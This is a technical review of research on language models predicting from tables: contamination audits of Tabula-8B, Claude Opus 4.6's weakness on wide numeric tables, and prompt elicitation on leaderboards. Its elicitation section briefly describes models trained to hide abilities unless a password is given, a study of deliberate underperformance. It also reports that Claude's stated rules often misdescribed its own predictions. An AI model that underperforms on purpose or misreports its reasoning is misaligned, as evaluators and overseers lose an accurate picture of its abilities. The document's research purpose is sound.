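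The answer format also seems to have affected their results. Without examples, base Llama did worse than random guessing, and its score jumped with a single example. Gardner and colleagues suggested that it needed an example or two to learn the format and the task. They scored by exact match, and Tabula-8B's answers had to include the closing marker. If they held base Llama to the same rule, it had to produce a marker that they had newly added to its vocabulary.

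### The same base model without the tables

Gorla and Puduppully (ICML 2026) retested Tabula-8B on 165 of these datasets, all from Kaggle. They compared it with base Llama and with Alpaca, their name for a version of Llama 3 8B they trained on 50,000 general instructions. These instructions include requests for health tips and an explanation of why 4/16 equals 1/4, but no tables.

Every model received four in-context examples and the same rows. Only the text around the rows differed, because Tabula-8B's prompt format has its own markers and Alpaca's has headings such as "Instruction" and "Response". The next table covers the 119 datasets with ordinary labels, 64 with two classes and 55 with more.

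| Model | Accuracy | Average lift (points) | Datasets at or below the majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama | 47.7% | −9.4 | 75.6% |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | +1.6 | 60.5% |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | +6.5 | 50.4% |

Tabula-8B gained 15.8 points over base Llama, and Alpaca gained 10.9, or 69% as much. Gorla and Puduppully therefore attribute 69% of Tabula-8B's gain to instruction tuning and the other 31% to training on tables.

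Tabula-8B never saw the 50,000 instructions, so this division isn't quite a breakdown of how it improved. The two models were trained separately from the same base model and may have improved in different ways. Still, the comparison shows that a gain of 10.9 points doesn't require training on tables.

The paper's abstract uses a more flattering figure, saying that Alpaca recovers 92.2% of Tabula-8B's performance. This is just the ratio of their average scores, 58.6 and 63.5. Always giving the most common label would average about 57.0% on these datasets, so by the same calculation it would recover 90%. Alpaca's average gain over that baseline is only a quarter of Tabula-8B's. Instruction tuning mostly raised a model that did worse than the baseline to roughly the baseline's level.

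Unusable answers probably explain much of base Llama's deficit. It scored 0.0% on a dataset of Netflix share prices, where the prompt lists four possible answers, and 0.5% on Tesla prices. Picking one of the listed options at random would score about 25%. On a weather dataset, base Llama scored 0.1% and Alpaca scored 60.4%. Base Llama's scores are too low to be explained by ignorance of the subject alone, even though each prompt included four solved examples.

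### Naming the quarter that contains a number

The other 46 datasets have numerical labels, such as prices. To turn these into classification tasks, Gardner and colleagues sorted each dataset's values and cut them into four groups of roughly equal size, called quartiles. The model has to name the group that contains the missing value. For a dataset of daily Bitcoin prices, the options are roughly:

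- less than 764
- between 764 and 7,698
- between 7,698 and 20,297
- greater than 20,297

Each group covers about a quarter of the days, not a quarter of the price range. The real options have many more digits, and the model has to copy out the right one.

This format was unfamiliar to Alpaca, so Gorla and Puduppully trained another version, Alpaca+Q, on the general instructions plus 10,000 quartile examples. The examples came from 20 of the 46 datasets, leaving 26 for testing. The table gives average lift in percentage points.

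| Model | All 26 datasets | 12 stock or financial datasets | 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.6 | – | – |
| Alpaca+Q | 25.8 | 48.2 | 6.7 |
| Tabula-8B | 34.0 | 66.1 | 6.5 |

The 10,000 examples closed 71% of the gap between Alpaca and Tabula-8B. All of Tabula-8B's remaining lead comes from the stock and financial datasets.

Those tasks are easier than they sound. The Bitcoin task is to predict a day's closing price, but the row already includes the "adjusted close", which is usually the same number. For 27 May 2019, both are 8,805.78. The model only has to copy that number and find the group it belongs to. Alpaca scored 32.6% on this dataset, Alpaca+Q 82.9% and Tabula-8B 99.1%.

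Gorla and Puduppully attribute Tabula-8B's lead on stock prices to leaked data, because they found many of the test rows in T4. But Tabula-8B had also been trained far more on matching numbers to ranges. Either the leaked data or this training would produce a lead on the stock datasets.

The two models are about level on the 14 other datasets, but neither does well. Some of the test data may also have appeared in training. Four of the 20 datasets behind the 10,000 examples concern insurance costs, as does one of the test datasets, on which Alpaca+Q scored 83.4%, compared with 65.9% for Tabula-8B and 32.4% for Alpaca. Kaggle often hosts several copies of a popular dataset, so Alpaca+Q may have trained on data from some of the same people. If the 14 include this test dataset, as its subject suggests, leaving it out lowers the average lift to about 2.8 points for Alpaca+Q and 3.9 for Tabula-8B,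 which keeps them nearly level but leaves very little lift to compare.

### High accuracy from common labels

Across all 165 datasets, Tabula-8B averaged 63.4% accuracy, which hides large differences between types of task.

| Task | Datasets | Tabula-8B's median lift (points) | Datasets with no positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | 2.5 | 30 |
| More than two classes | 55 | −0.3 | 30 |
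| Quartiles | 46 | 32.6 | 5 |

On a dataset about space missions, for example, Tabula-8B scored 90.4% against a baseline of 90.3%.

Lift also depends on how far the baseline is from perfect accuracy. When one label covers 90% of the rows, no model can gain more than 10 points, whereas a perfect model would gain about 73 on quartile tasks. This explains some of the difference between the task types. Dividing lift by the maximum possible gain removes much of this effect, but a large difference remains. Tabula-8B's average lift was about 15% of the maximum on the 119 ordinary datasets and about 50% on the quartile ones.

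The majority-class baseline has an advantage of its own, because Gorla and Puduppully took the most common label from the test set, while a model with four examples can't know how common each label is. Cohen's kappa suggests that Tabula-8B had learned something even on some datasets where its lift was close to zero or negative. Its kappa was 0.24 on the space missions dataset and 0.17 on the Uber trips dataset, and was negative on only 12 of the 165 datasets.

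### Test rows in the training collection

Gardner and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing column names. They estimated that at most a third of their test datasets might appear in T4, and saw no clear effect on the results. Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was larger on the datasets with no match.

Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for individual rows from the datasets on which Tabula-8B scored highest. The model had scored 99.6% at predicting whether married women were in the labour force, and all 753 rows of that dataset were in T4 with their labels. Some of the columns had different names, such as "k618" instead of "kids618" for the number of older children. A check based on column names can miss copies like this, so some of the datasets that Gardner and colleagues counted as clean may have been contaminated.

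The paper then says that the model saw all these rows and labels in training, which doesn't follow. Tabula-8B trained on only about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens, so any one table had roughly an 8% chance of inclusion if the sampling was even. Training also rewarded only predictions of the chosen label column, so a copy of the table would have taught the model most if the program had chosen the column about the labour force.

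A model could also get 99.6% on this dataset without having seen the rows before, because they include the woman's hours of work and her wage. In one of the paper's printed examples both are zero, and a woman with no hours and no wage is very likely to be outside the labour force.

Individual test rows from the Bitcoin dataset appear in up to four separate parts of T4, each time with the closing price. If the model had an independent 8% chance of seeing each of four copies, it would have about a 28% chance of seeing at least one. It is reasonable to suspect leakage here too, but the copies alone don't prove it.

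The weekday example involves a less obvious kind of leak. Tabula-8B scored 99.4% on a dataset of workouts on Peloton exercise equipment, where the task is to name the day of the week from the date and other details. Gorla and Puduppully found no Peloton workouts in T4, so a search for copied rows would not have flagged the dataset. But they found 844 rows from unrelated tables that paired 30 November 2021 with "Tuesday", 637 of them from power grid monitoring. The model could have memorised the weekday of each date without doing any calendar arithmetic or learning anything about workouts.

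The researchers report contamination in eight of Tabula-8B's ten highest-scoring datasets. They also report it in eight of the ten datasets that contribute most to its lead over Alpaca on ordinary classification. These seem to be the same eight, but five of them are quartile tasks, which aren't among the 119 ordinary datasets. When the researchers removed the five ordinary datasets with documented problems, Tabula-8B's average lead over Alpaca fell only from 4.9 to 4.1 points, so the known leaks explain little of that lead. The rest could come from leaks the search missed or from something useful that Tabula-8B learned from tables.

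The two researchers also looked only at datasets on which Tabula-8B scored high. If T4 is just as likely to contain copies of the low-scoring datasets, having a copy there doesn't explain a high score. Searching T4 for some of those low-scoring datasets would have tested this. A full search of T4 was too large for them. With a closed model such as Claude Opus 4.6, outsiders can't search the training data at all and have to look for signs of memorisation in the replies.

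### Did 10,000 examples bring out an ability or teach one?

Gorla and Puduppully describe the gain from Alpaca to Alpaca+Q as familiarity with the format. If so, Alpaca could already do the quartile tasks, and its low score reflected a failure to elicit that ability. But the 10,000 training examples came from real tables with correct labels, on subjects including gold prices, Roblox's share price, laptop prices and house prices, so they could also have taught the model how columns relate to labels.

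A low starting score can't settle the matter. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a model with a hidden ability and a model without the ability can start from the same score, and both can improve with training. They propose measuring how much usable information the model absorbs from its training examples. The calculation goes as follows:

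1. Show the model each training example before it learns from that example, and record its surprise at the correct label. If the model gave the label a probability of *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A label with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter costs 2.
2. When training is over, measure the finished model's average surprise on new examples.
3. Subtract that average from each surprise recorded in step 1, and add up the differences.

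In symbols, with ℓᵢ for the surprise at example *i* and *L* for the finished model's average,

excess description length = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*).

Suppose two models both start at 2 bits of surprise per label and finish at 0.5. The first gets there after 20 examples, so it absorbs at most 20 × 1.5 = 30 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, averaging 0.75 bits above its final level, so it absorbs about 7,500 bits. Their scores before and after training could be identical, but the first model seems to have needed only a hint, while the second seems to have had to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues add that learning the answer format tends to appear as a separate change early in training.

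Scoring Alpaca+Q after 100 examples, after 1,000 and so on would give a rougher version of the same test. Results from other models suggest that bringing out an ability a model already has should take far fewer than 10,000 examples. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the abilities in full without the password. This doesn't show that Alpaca+Q improved by learning a new ability, however, because most of its gain might have come from the first few dozen examples.

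The full table of results contains better evidence, because it includes Alpaca+Q's scores on datasets that have nothing to do with quartiles.

| Dataset | Most common label | Base Llama | Alpaca | Alpaca+Q | Tabula-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday of a Peloton workout | 21.2% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 94.2% | 99.4% |
| Type of a Pokémon | 14.0% | 67.7% | 88.2% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Cost of medical insurance (quartile) | 25.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% | 83.4% | 65.9% |

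The weekday result is hard to explain as something learned from the 10,000 examples. Accuracy rose from 21% to 94%, yet none of the 20 datasets behind the examples appears to be about days of the week. Llama 3 had probably seen the weekdays of many dates in its original training, or could work them out, and the quartile examples somehow made it use this ability. Alpaca's score equals the baseline to three digits, which suggests it always gave the same day.

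This also weakens the argument about leaked weekdays. Alpaca+Q never trained on T4, so the 844 rows from power grids and buses can't be necessary for a score of 94%. At most, they account for Tabula-8B's last five points. Similarly, all 98 of the Pokémon that Alpaca got wrong appear in T4 with their correct types, but Alpaca+Q got most of the way to Tabula-8B's score without T4.

On insurance costs, Alpaca+Q more likely learned about the data than just the answer format, since it had been trained on four datasets on the same subject and beat Tabula-8B by more than 17 points. On stock prices, either explanation is plausible. The gold and Roblox examples may have taught Alpaca+Q that the adjusted close reveals the answer, or they may only have made it better at copying out a long range.

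The same 10,000 examples therefore seem to have brought out some existing abilities and taught some new ones, and the average gain of 20 points doesn't separate the two effects. The examples didn't always help. On a dataset about academics in Pakistan, accuracy fell from 28.1% to 2.4%, while always giving the most common label would have scored 65.0%.

Two further tests would help show whether the model learned the answer format or learned about tables. The first would train it on quartile examples from subjects that don't appear in the test sets, leaving out share prices and insurance. The second would leave base Llama untrained and choose its answers by comparing label probabilities. If the score still stayed near the baseline, that would be much stronger evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

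### How far the findings extend

The re-examination covers one model and one of the five benchmarks that Gardner and colleagues used. Its 165 datasets are also not all independent tests. At least eight of the 64 two-class datasets appear to be copies of the same diabetes data, since all are about diabetes and have a baseline of exactly 65.1%. Tabula-8B scored 68–71% on each.

The paper's wider claim that other language models for tables have the same problems rests on a review of five publications rather than on new tests. None of the five compared its results with a majority-class baseline, which leaves a gap in the evidence for those models but doesn't show that they fail. In a talk, *A Tale of Two Audits*, Puduppully (2026) sums up the findings as "Format adaptation + memorization, not tabular reasoning", which is a stronger conclusion than the results support. Alpaca+Q's success with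 weekdays shows that knowledge already in the base model also matters, and Tabula-8B's lead of about four points on ordinary classification still has no established cause.

Other research agrees that training on tables adds less than it might seem to. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Matters for Table LLMs?*, trained three base models on each of four existing table datasets and found that the choice of base model mattered more than the table data. Gardner and colleagues had seen a similar effect, with their method giving better results on each newer version of Llama, from 1 to 3. Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, compared language models, including multi-agent systems, with software that automatically builds conventional prediction models. The conventional models generalised more consistently, and the researchers call for benchmarks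 free of contamination.

Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt don't appear to have published a reply as of December 2026. The most direct test of the contamination claim would be to remove the leaked tables from T4, retrain Tabula-8B and see which scores fall. Their code and data are public, and the original training run used less than a tenth of T4.

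## Claude Opus 4.6 on wide numeric tables: a low score that format did not explain

Unusable answers explain much of base Llama's poor performance next to Tabula-8B. They can't explain the low scores that *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) reports for Claude Opus 4.6, because the researchers' program rejected any reply it couldn't read and asked again. With labelled rows in the prompt and no tools, the model closed only about 42% of the gap between always giving the most common label and the best of eight classical methods. The researchers tested five explanations and found support for only one, which was that accuracy fell as they added columns. Their test of format was narrow, though, and results from other models suggest that access to code or further training could raise the score a lot.

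### Three files and no column names

Claude Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from February 2026, since replaced by stronger ones. Each request contained three CSV files: the training rows, their labels, and the test rows. With the patient table, they would look like this:

```
x_train    y_train    x_test
0,1        0          0,1
71,1       1          66,1
34,0       0
58,1       0
```

The top line of each file numbers the columns from 0. The prompt doesn't identify the columns or the subject, so the model has to learn the rule from the numbers alone.

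The model's instructions were to analyse the training data and end its reply with a list of predictions. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens, but each request timed out after 60 seconds, and the program then retried, up to ten attempts in all. If the time limit covered the whole reply, this procedure favoured short replies over longer, more careful ones.

For each dataset, the researchers split the rows into five parts, used each part in turn as the test set, and repeated this with five different splits. The eight classical classifiers saw the same rows. They included logistic regression, a random forest, and three versions of nearest neighbours, which gives a new row the label of the training rows most similar to it. To average over datasets, the researchers rescaled accuracy:

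normalised score = (accuracy − majority-class baseline) / (best classical accuracy − majority-class baseline).

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.42 on this scale, with a raw accuracy of 64.3%.

Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which builds Nexus, a prediction model for tables. Czarnecki, of Voylab, co-wrote the Nexus white paper. Their article recommends purpose-built table models and cites Nexus, so a poor result for language models suits them. But they give the exact prompt and settings, which makes the experiment easy to repeat.

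### A test for memorised datasets

The researchers started with 17 well-known public datasets and two synthetic ones. Claude had almost certainly seen some of the public datasets during its own training, so they looked for signs of memorization by withholding one class at a time. For example, the Iris dataset contains measurements of three species of flower. The researchers removed every flower of one species from the training rows and asked Claude to label those flowers. A classical method scores zero on this test because it can only give labels that appear in its training rows.

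Claude labelled the withheld rows almost perfectly for Iris and a breast-cancer dataset, and often correctly for wine and banknote datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki call this direct evidence of memorisation and excluded all four datasets.

The model could also infer these labels instead of recalling them. In the standard instruction, labels are defined as whole numbers starting from 0. If the training labels are 0 and 1 and the test rows resemble neither group, 2 is a sensible guess. For the breast-cancer data, the training file would contain only one label, but class 0 and class 1 both appear in the instruction. The classes in these four datasets are fairly easy to tell apart, so rows from a missing class would stand out.

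Claude probably remembered some of the data, but the test can't separate memory from this kind of inference. Running the test on newly generated, well-separated groups would help, since no model could have memorised them. If Claude also scored high on those, the researchers may have excluded datasets that it handled well by legitimate means, in which case the 0.42 average would be too low.

They also dropped four datasets on which no classical method beat the majority-class baseline. One of these contains finished games of tic-tac-toe, labeled by whether X won. The nine squares fully determine the label, so the classical methods' failure suggests a mistake in preparing the data. The 11 remaining datasets have 4–60 columns and 150–690 rows.

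### Four explanations that the researchers rejected

| Suspected cause | What the researchers changed | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Moved one class away from another in five steps | Small improvement, to about 0.4 at full separation |
| CSV format | Added the correct answer as an extra column | Perfect or nearly so on most tables |
| Long numbers | Rounded to 8, 4 or 1 decimal places | No change |
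| Too many test rows per request | Sent all the test rows, half or a quarter at a time | 0.422, 0.412 and 0.407 |

To vary the overlap between two classes, the researchers shifted one of them in steps along the line between their centres. At the final step, the classes no longer overlapped along that line, and all eight classical methods did well, but Claude improved less than any of them.

This rules out overlap as the whole explanation, but the test depends on the number of columns. The line between the centres combines all the columns, so two classes can be fully separated along it and still overlap in every column. Separation might help much more in a table with two columns.

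Rounding the numbers made them shorter but didn't improve Claude's score. The rounding can't have removed much useful information, because the classical methods did no worse with it. Asking Claude to predict fewer test rows at a time didn't help either.

### Adding columns without adding a new subject

Wide datasets differ from narrow ones in many ways besides width. Garnelo and Czarnecki therefore made versions of the same dataset with different numbers of columns, using random projection:

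1. Take a table with *D* columns and choose a new number of columns, *d*, from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to *D*.
2. For each new column, draw a random weight for every original column.
3. Multiply each original value in a row by its weight and add up the results. In symbols, the new column *k* is *z*ₖ = Σ *r*ⱼₖ*x*ⱼ.
4. Keep the labels, replace the old columns with the new ones, and test all nine methods on the same splits.

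If the weights are 0.2 for age and 0.9 for smoking, Ana's new value is 0.2 × 71 + 0.9 × 1 = 15.1. Each new column mixes all the old ones, so a table with more new columns generally keeps more of the original information.

As columns were added, the classical methods' normalised scores stayed flat or rose by up to 0.012 per column, while Claude's fell by 0.009. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better than the majority-class baseline on most datasets, although only six of the 11 datasets are that wide, and two of those are synthetic.

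The researchers then widened 20 simple two-column tasks to as many as 64 columns. Every new column is a weighted sum of the original two numbers, so almost any two of the 64 contain all the information needed. Claude could have ignored the other 62 and done as well as before, but its accuracy fell sharply. Telling Claude to use only the first two columns would show whether it can't handle the extra columns or just doesn't ignore them unless told to.

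This is better evidence of a limit than TabLens's complexity threshold of about 9, which came from random data that gave the models nothing to learn from.

Classical methods don't have this problem because they do exact arithmetic. Each request for the 32-column synthetic tables has 120 training rows and 30 test rows. Finding the nearest neighbour of one test row takes 120 × 32 = 3,840 subtractions, and all 30 take 115,200. A computer does this almost instantly. Random projection also roughly preserves which rows are close together. Claude can't write out that many steps in 16,000 tokens, so it has to judge similarity some other way, which probably gets harder as rows get longer. Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim to know the mechanism.

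Prompt length is another possible cause, because each added column makes the prompt longer. None of the five tests varies the number of training rows. A test that removed rows as it added columns, keeping the total number of cells constant, would separate the effect of width from that of length.

### The same problem in GPT-5 mini, with one exception

Results from an earlier paper support the finding on columns. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several models up to 1,024 labelled rows without column names. Two of their datasets, LED7 and LED24, simulate a faulty digital display, and the task is to name the digit. LED7 has one column for each of the display's seven segments, and LED24 adds 17 irrelevant columns. A third dataset, TwoNorm, is synthetic and has 20 columns and two classes.

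| Accuracy with 512 examples | LED7 | LED24 | TwoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.6% | 9.1% | 87.6% |
| o3-mini | 57.3% | 12.3% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.4% | 11.7% | 74.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.8% | 55.8% | 97.0% |
| Random forest | 68.8% | 69.4% | 95.9% |

Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%. GPT-5 mini nearly matched the random forest when the table had seven columns, but did no better than guessing when it had 24. The nearest-neighbours method also lost accuracy, because irrelevant columns distort the distances between rows, but it lost far less than GPT-5 mini did.

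Language models can do well on tables with many columns, as TwoNorm shows. One of its classes tends to have higher numbers in every column, so a model only has to notice whether a row's numbers are mostly high or mostly low. On LED24, the model has to find the seven columns that matter and consider them together. The number of columns therefore seems to matter most when the model has to combine columns precisely.

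### What the test of CSV format leaves open

In Garnelo and Czarnecki's test of format, Claude could find the answer in one column among about 60 others and copy it. This rules out a general inability to read columns in CSV, but the researchers didn't try Markdown, key-value lines or any other format for the same data.

The test also leaves out a step of the real task, matching each training row to its label. In a table of decimals, a column containing only 0s and 1s is easy to spot, so Claude might have found the answer without doing this matching. In the main experiment, the labels are in a separate file without row numbers, so the label for the 87th row is on the 87th line of that file. Singha and colleagues had suggested a similar problem for GPT-3.5, which found rows less reliably when it had to match positions across separate lists. Wider rows put more text between one row and the next,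 which could make it harder to keep count.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to suspect the layout. The researchers asked Claude to label points in the 20 two-column tasks and explain its rule, again with the labels in a separate file. On ten of the tasks, its predictions didn't match the pattern in the data, even with only two columns. In the paper's other two-column experiment, each point's label was beside it, and Claude's predictions closely resembled those of a sensible classical method. This is only weak evidence, because the experiments also differed in the number of labelled points and the form of the reply.

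Other studies suggest that format is not the main problem. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) compared key-value rows with sentences on 18 datasets, using GPT-4.1 nano and mini. The median difference in error was 0.003, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The 126 students who ran the tests followed the same protocol, but the standard deviation of their error rates for the same dataset and prompt was typically about 15% of the average. Small differences in how they followed it apparently mattered far more than the choice of format.

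Ding's comparison used at most five examples, so it doesn't show what happens with hundreds of rows and a separate label file. Dong and colleagues put each label at the end of its row, and GPT-5 mini still failed on LED24, so separate files can't be the whole explanation for failures on wide tables. Adding the labels to Claude's training file as a last column would be a simple way to test how much the separate file contributed to the low score.

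### A recognisable method in two dimensions but not in many

To see how Claude makes its predictions, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave it 60 labelled points from each two-column task and asked it to label 400 other points arranged in a grid. They repeated this ten times with those points in different orders and took the most common answer for each point.

The predictions agreed 91.6% of the time with a Gaussian process, which bases each prediction mainly on nearby points, and 91.0% of the time with the single nearest neighbour. Most disagreements were near the boundaries between classes. Qwen3-235B's predictions also most closely resembled those of distance-based methods.

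On the real datasets, the researchers compared Claude with 252 versions of classical models, and none agreed with it more than 64.8% of the time. They then tested whether Claude behaves like a classical model that defaults to the most common label more often as tables get wider. For each of the 252, they replaced a share of the predictions with that label and let the share depend on the number of columns. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 points.

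Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often Claude gives the same answer when a request is repeated. The researchers used the default sampling settings, which involve some randomness. Taking the most common of ten answers removes most of this randomness from the two-column result, but the researchers didn't do this for the real datasets. If Claude gave its preferred answer 70% of the time, even a perfect imitation of its preferences would match its answers only 70% of the time, and 64.8% would be close to the maximum. Sending each request twice would show how consistent Claude's answers are.

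Claude's explanations don't reveal how it made its predictions either. The rule it stated matched the pattern in the data on only six of the 20 two-column tasks. On four others, its predictions were largely right but its stated rule was wrong.

### Letting the model write and run code

Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded tools because they wanted to measure the model and not the software around it. That makes sense for studying how a model learns from a prompt, but someone with a table to analyse usually wants good predictions, however the model gets them. Fitting a logistic regression takes a few lines of Python, and the computer does the arithmetic that the model can't do in its reply. For that person, a model can do the task if it can choose a suitable method, write the code and check the result.

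The paper has no score for Claude Opus 4.6 with code on the same 11 datasets, so the comparison has to use other models. In *TopBench*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without Python on questions such as what insurance bill a 51-year-old man with certain characteristics should expect. They also tested prompts that described the columns and named the one to predict. The scores below combine accuracy on categorical answers with closeness on numerical ones.

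| Model | Text only | With Python | Python and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Python alone helped less than one might expect, even though it let the models use whole tables that were too long for the prompt. Ji and colleagues found that models often looked up similar records instead of fitting a predictive model. Qwen did this so often that access to code lowered its score, and the description recovered nearly all of the loss. A conventional set of prediction models, given the correct target and the person's details in structured form, scored 0.76, so the language models with Python were well short of what the data allowed.

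Agents do much better when the task is explicit and they have time to try several approaches. In *TabFM-Auto*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash up to six hours on each of the 51 datasets in TabArena, a benchmark for prediction from tables. The agent could train and combine any models. TabArena reports Elo ratings, which are higher for methods that win more head-to-head comparisons.

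| System | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1360 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1420 |
| Coding agent with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1469 |
| AutoGluon 1.3, four hours | 1490 |
| TabFM, no language model | 1785 |
| TabFM with a Claude Opus 5 agent | 2013 |

By the usual Elo formula, the coding agent should beat a default random forest about 94% of the time. Claude without tools was far behind the best classical method in Garnelo and Czarnecki's tests, while this agent finished ahead of strong, tuned classical methods. The two results involve different models and datasets, so the improvement isn't due to tools alone.

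Most of the last entry's rating comes from TabFM, Google's prediction model for tables, so it shouldn't be read as a score for Claude Opus 5. The agent left TabFM unchanged and improved its input data and output predictions.

The agents' contribution still depended partly on column names. On 17 datasets whose names or descriptions identified real quantities, they reduced TabFM's error by 7–8%, compared with 2–3% on datasets with anonymous or generic columns. In an aircraft noise dataset, for example, the agents recognised the measurements and added columns calculated from standard acoustics formulas. Garnelo and Czarnecki's numbered columns would hide this kind of information from a model, whether or not it had tools.

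Some agents are also much less reliable than others. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) gave ten open-weight models 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a predictor for each of four recent Kaggle competitions. In the competition about bank customers, the best model's median ROC-AUC was 0.927 with 4 minutes and 0.928 with 20, while one small model's was only 0.813 with 20. These medians exclude runs that produced no valid submission.

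### Training a model to learn from many rows

Further training can also improve predictions made without tools. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about three million synthetic tables with 5–50 columns and up to 1,024 labelled rows. They converted every number to a whole number from 0 to 999 and left out column names. The table shows average accuracy on 32 datasets not used in training.

| Examples in prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | After further training | GPT-5 mini | Random forest |
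|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8% | 58.4% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| 64 | 57.2% | 70.0% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| 512 | 60.1% | 75.3% | 62.5% | 77.7% |

The gain from training grew from 6.6 points with eight examples to 15.2 with 512. If the model had learned only the answer format, the gain should have been roughly the same at every number of examples, unless long prompts also caused more unreadable replies. The model more likely learned to use the labelled rows better. Bringing out an existing ability should also take far fewer than three million training tables, so most of this gain probably isn't elicitation. The training tables were synthetic, so leaked test data can't explain the gain, though it might for Tabula-8B.

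Irrelevant columns still lowered the model's score after retraining, from 66.9% on LED7 to 48.4% on LED24. The LED24 score was still much better than the original model's 11.7%.

In *TabGemma*, Schindler, Schambach and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B further on real tables and had a search program pick the 128 training rows most similar to each test row. The resulting model scored 79.3% on text-rich tables, against 71.5% for a random forest, and 84.8% on TabArena, where numbers matter more and the random forest scored 87.6%. Applying Garnelo and Czarnecki's scale to the TabArena averages gives TabGemma a normalised score of about 0.73, compared with 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.6, though the two scores come from different datasets. The original Gemma scored only 4.6% on the text-rich tables, where always guessing the most common label scored 53.0%, so much of TabGemma's improvement there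 must have come from learning to answer in the right form. TabGemma did worse as tables got wider.

*VRLLM* provides the clearest evidence that width isn't a fixed barrier. Researchers at Visa fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, on billions of labelled card transactions with hundreds of columns. At Visa's chosen false-alarm rate, it caught 38.3% of the target cases, compared with 37.5% for the company's production model. Much larger language models caught none without task-specific training, though they may still have ranked cases better than chance, because a model can do that and catch none at a strict cut-off. Training on billions of examples goes well beyond elicitation, but the result shows that a language model can learn to make accurate predictions from very wide rows written as text.

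## Fixed-prompt leaderboards and the search for a model's best score

Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 one prompt and no tools, so their result doesn't show how much a more determined effort would have raised its score. Public leaderboards have the same problem, because they usually give every model the same prompt and publish one number. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities instead work hard to raise the score. In a test of six models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average by nearly 6 points but didn't change the models' overall ranking. When evaluators try many prompts and keep the best score, that score is partly luck.

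### One prompt for every model

Giving every model the same prompt keeps developers from gaining an advantage in the rankings by writing better prompts. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a set of leaderboards from Stanford, uses simple, generic prompts partly because its creators wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". On this view, needing special wording is a defect that a model's score should reflect.

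A shared prompt can still suit one model better than another. For models A and B,

difference in scores = difference in best scores − difference in elicitation gaps.

Suppose model A could reach 70% with its best prompt and model B could reach 66%. If the shared prompt lowers A's score by 10 points and B's by only 2, the leaderboard will show 60% for A and 64% for B. That ranking is correct for the shared prompt, but it reverses the order of the models' best scores. The leaderboard preserves the difference between best scores only if both models lose the same number of points, and experiments with separators and spacing showed that a format that helps one model can hurt another.

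### Software that searches for a prompt

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much this matters on HELM. They tested six models, all now outdated: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. The paper was first posted in November 2025 as *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust Evaluation of Language Models*.

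Three of the seven benchmarks are general: MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The other four are medical: MedCalc-Bench, Medec, HeadQA and MedBullets. None of these benchmarks tests models on tables. The closest is MedCalc-Bench, in which the model has to calculate a value from a patient note written in ordinary prose.

The researchers used DSPy, a software framework that treats the wording of a prompt as something to optimise. The user specifies the inputs, the output and the measure of success, and the software can then search for instructions and examples. They compared five methods:

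1. HELM's usual zero-shot prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning.
2. The same instruction in DSPy's layout.
3. The same again, with a request to reason step by step.
4. BFRS, which adds examples. The model first answers training questions, and the software keeps its successful answers as candidate examples. It then tries 16 random sets of up to three examples and keeps the set that scores highest on separate validation questions.
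5. MIPROv2, which also rewrites the instruction. A language model proposes new instructions after seeing a summary of the dataset, some examples and the results so far. The software uses the scores from earlier trials to predict which combination of instruction and examples to try next, for 13 trials in all.

The prompts from BFRS and MIPROv2 also included a request for reasoning. Neither search used the test questions. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

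| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy layout | With reasoning | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
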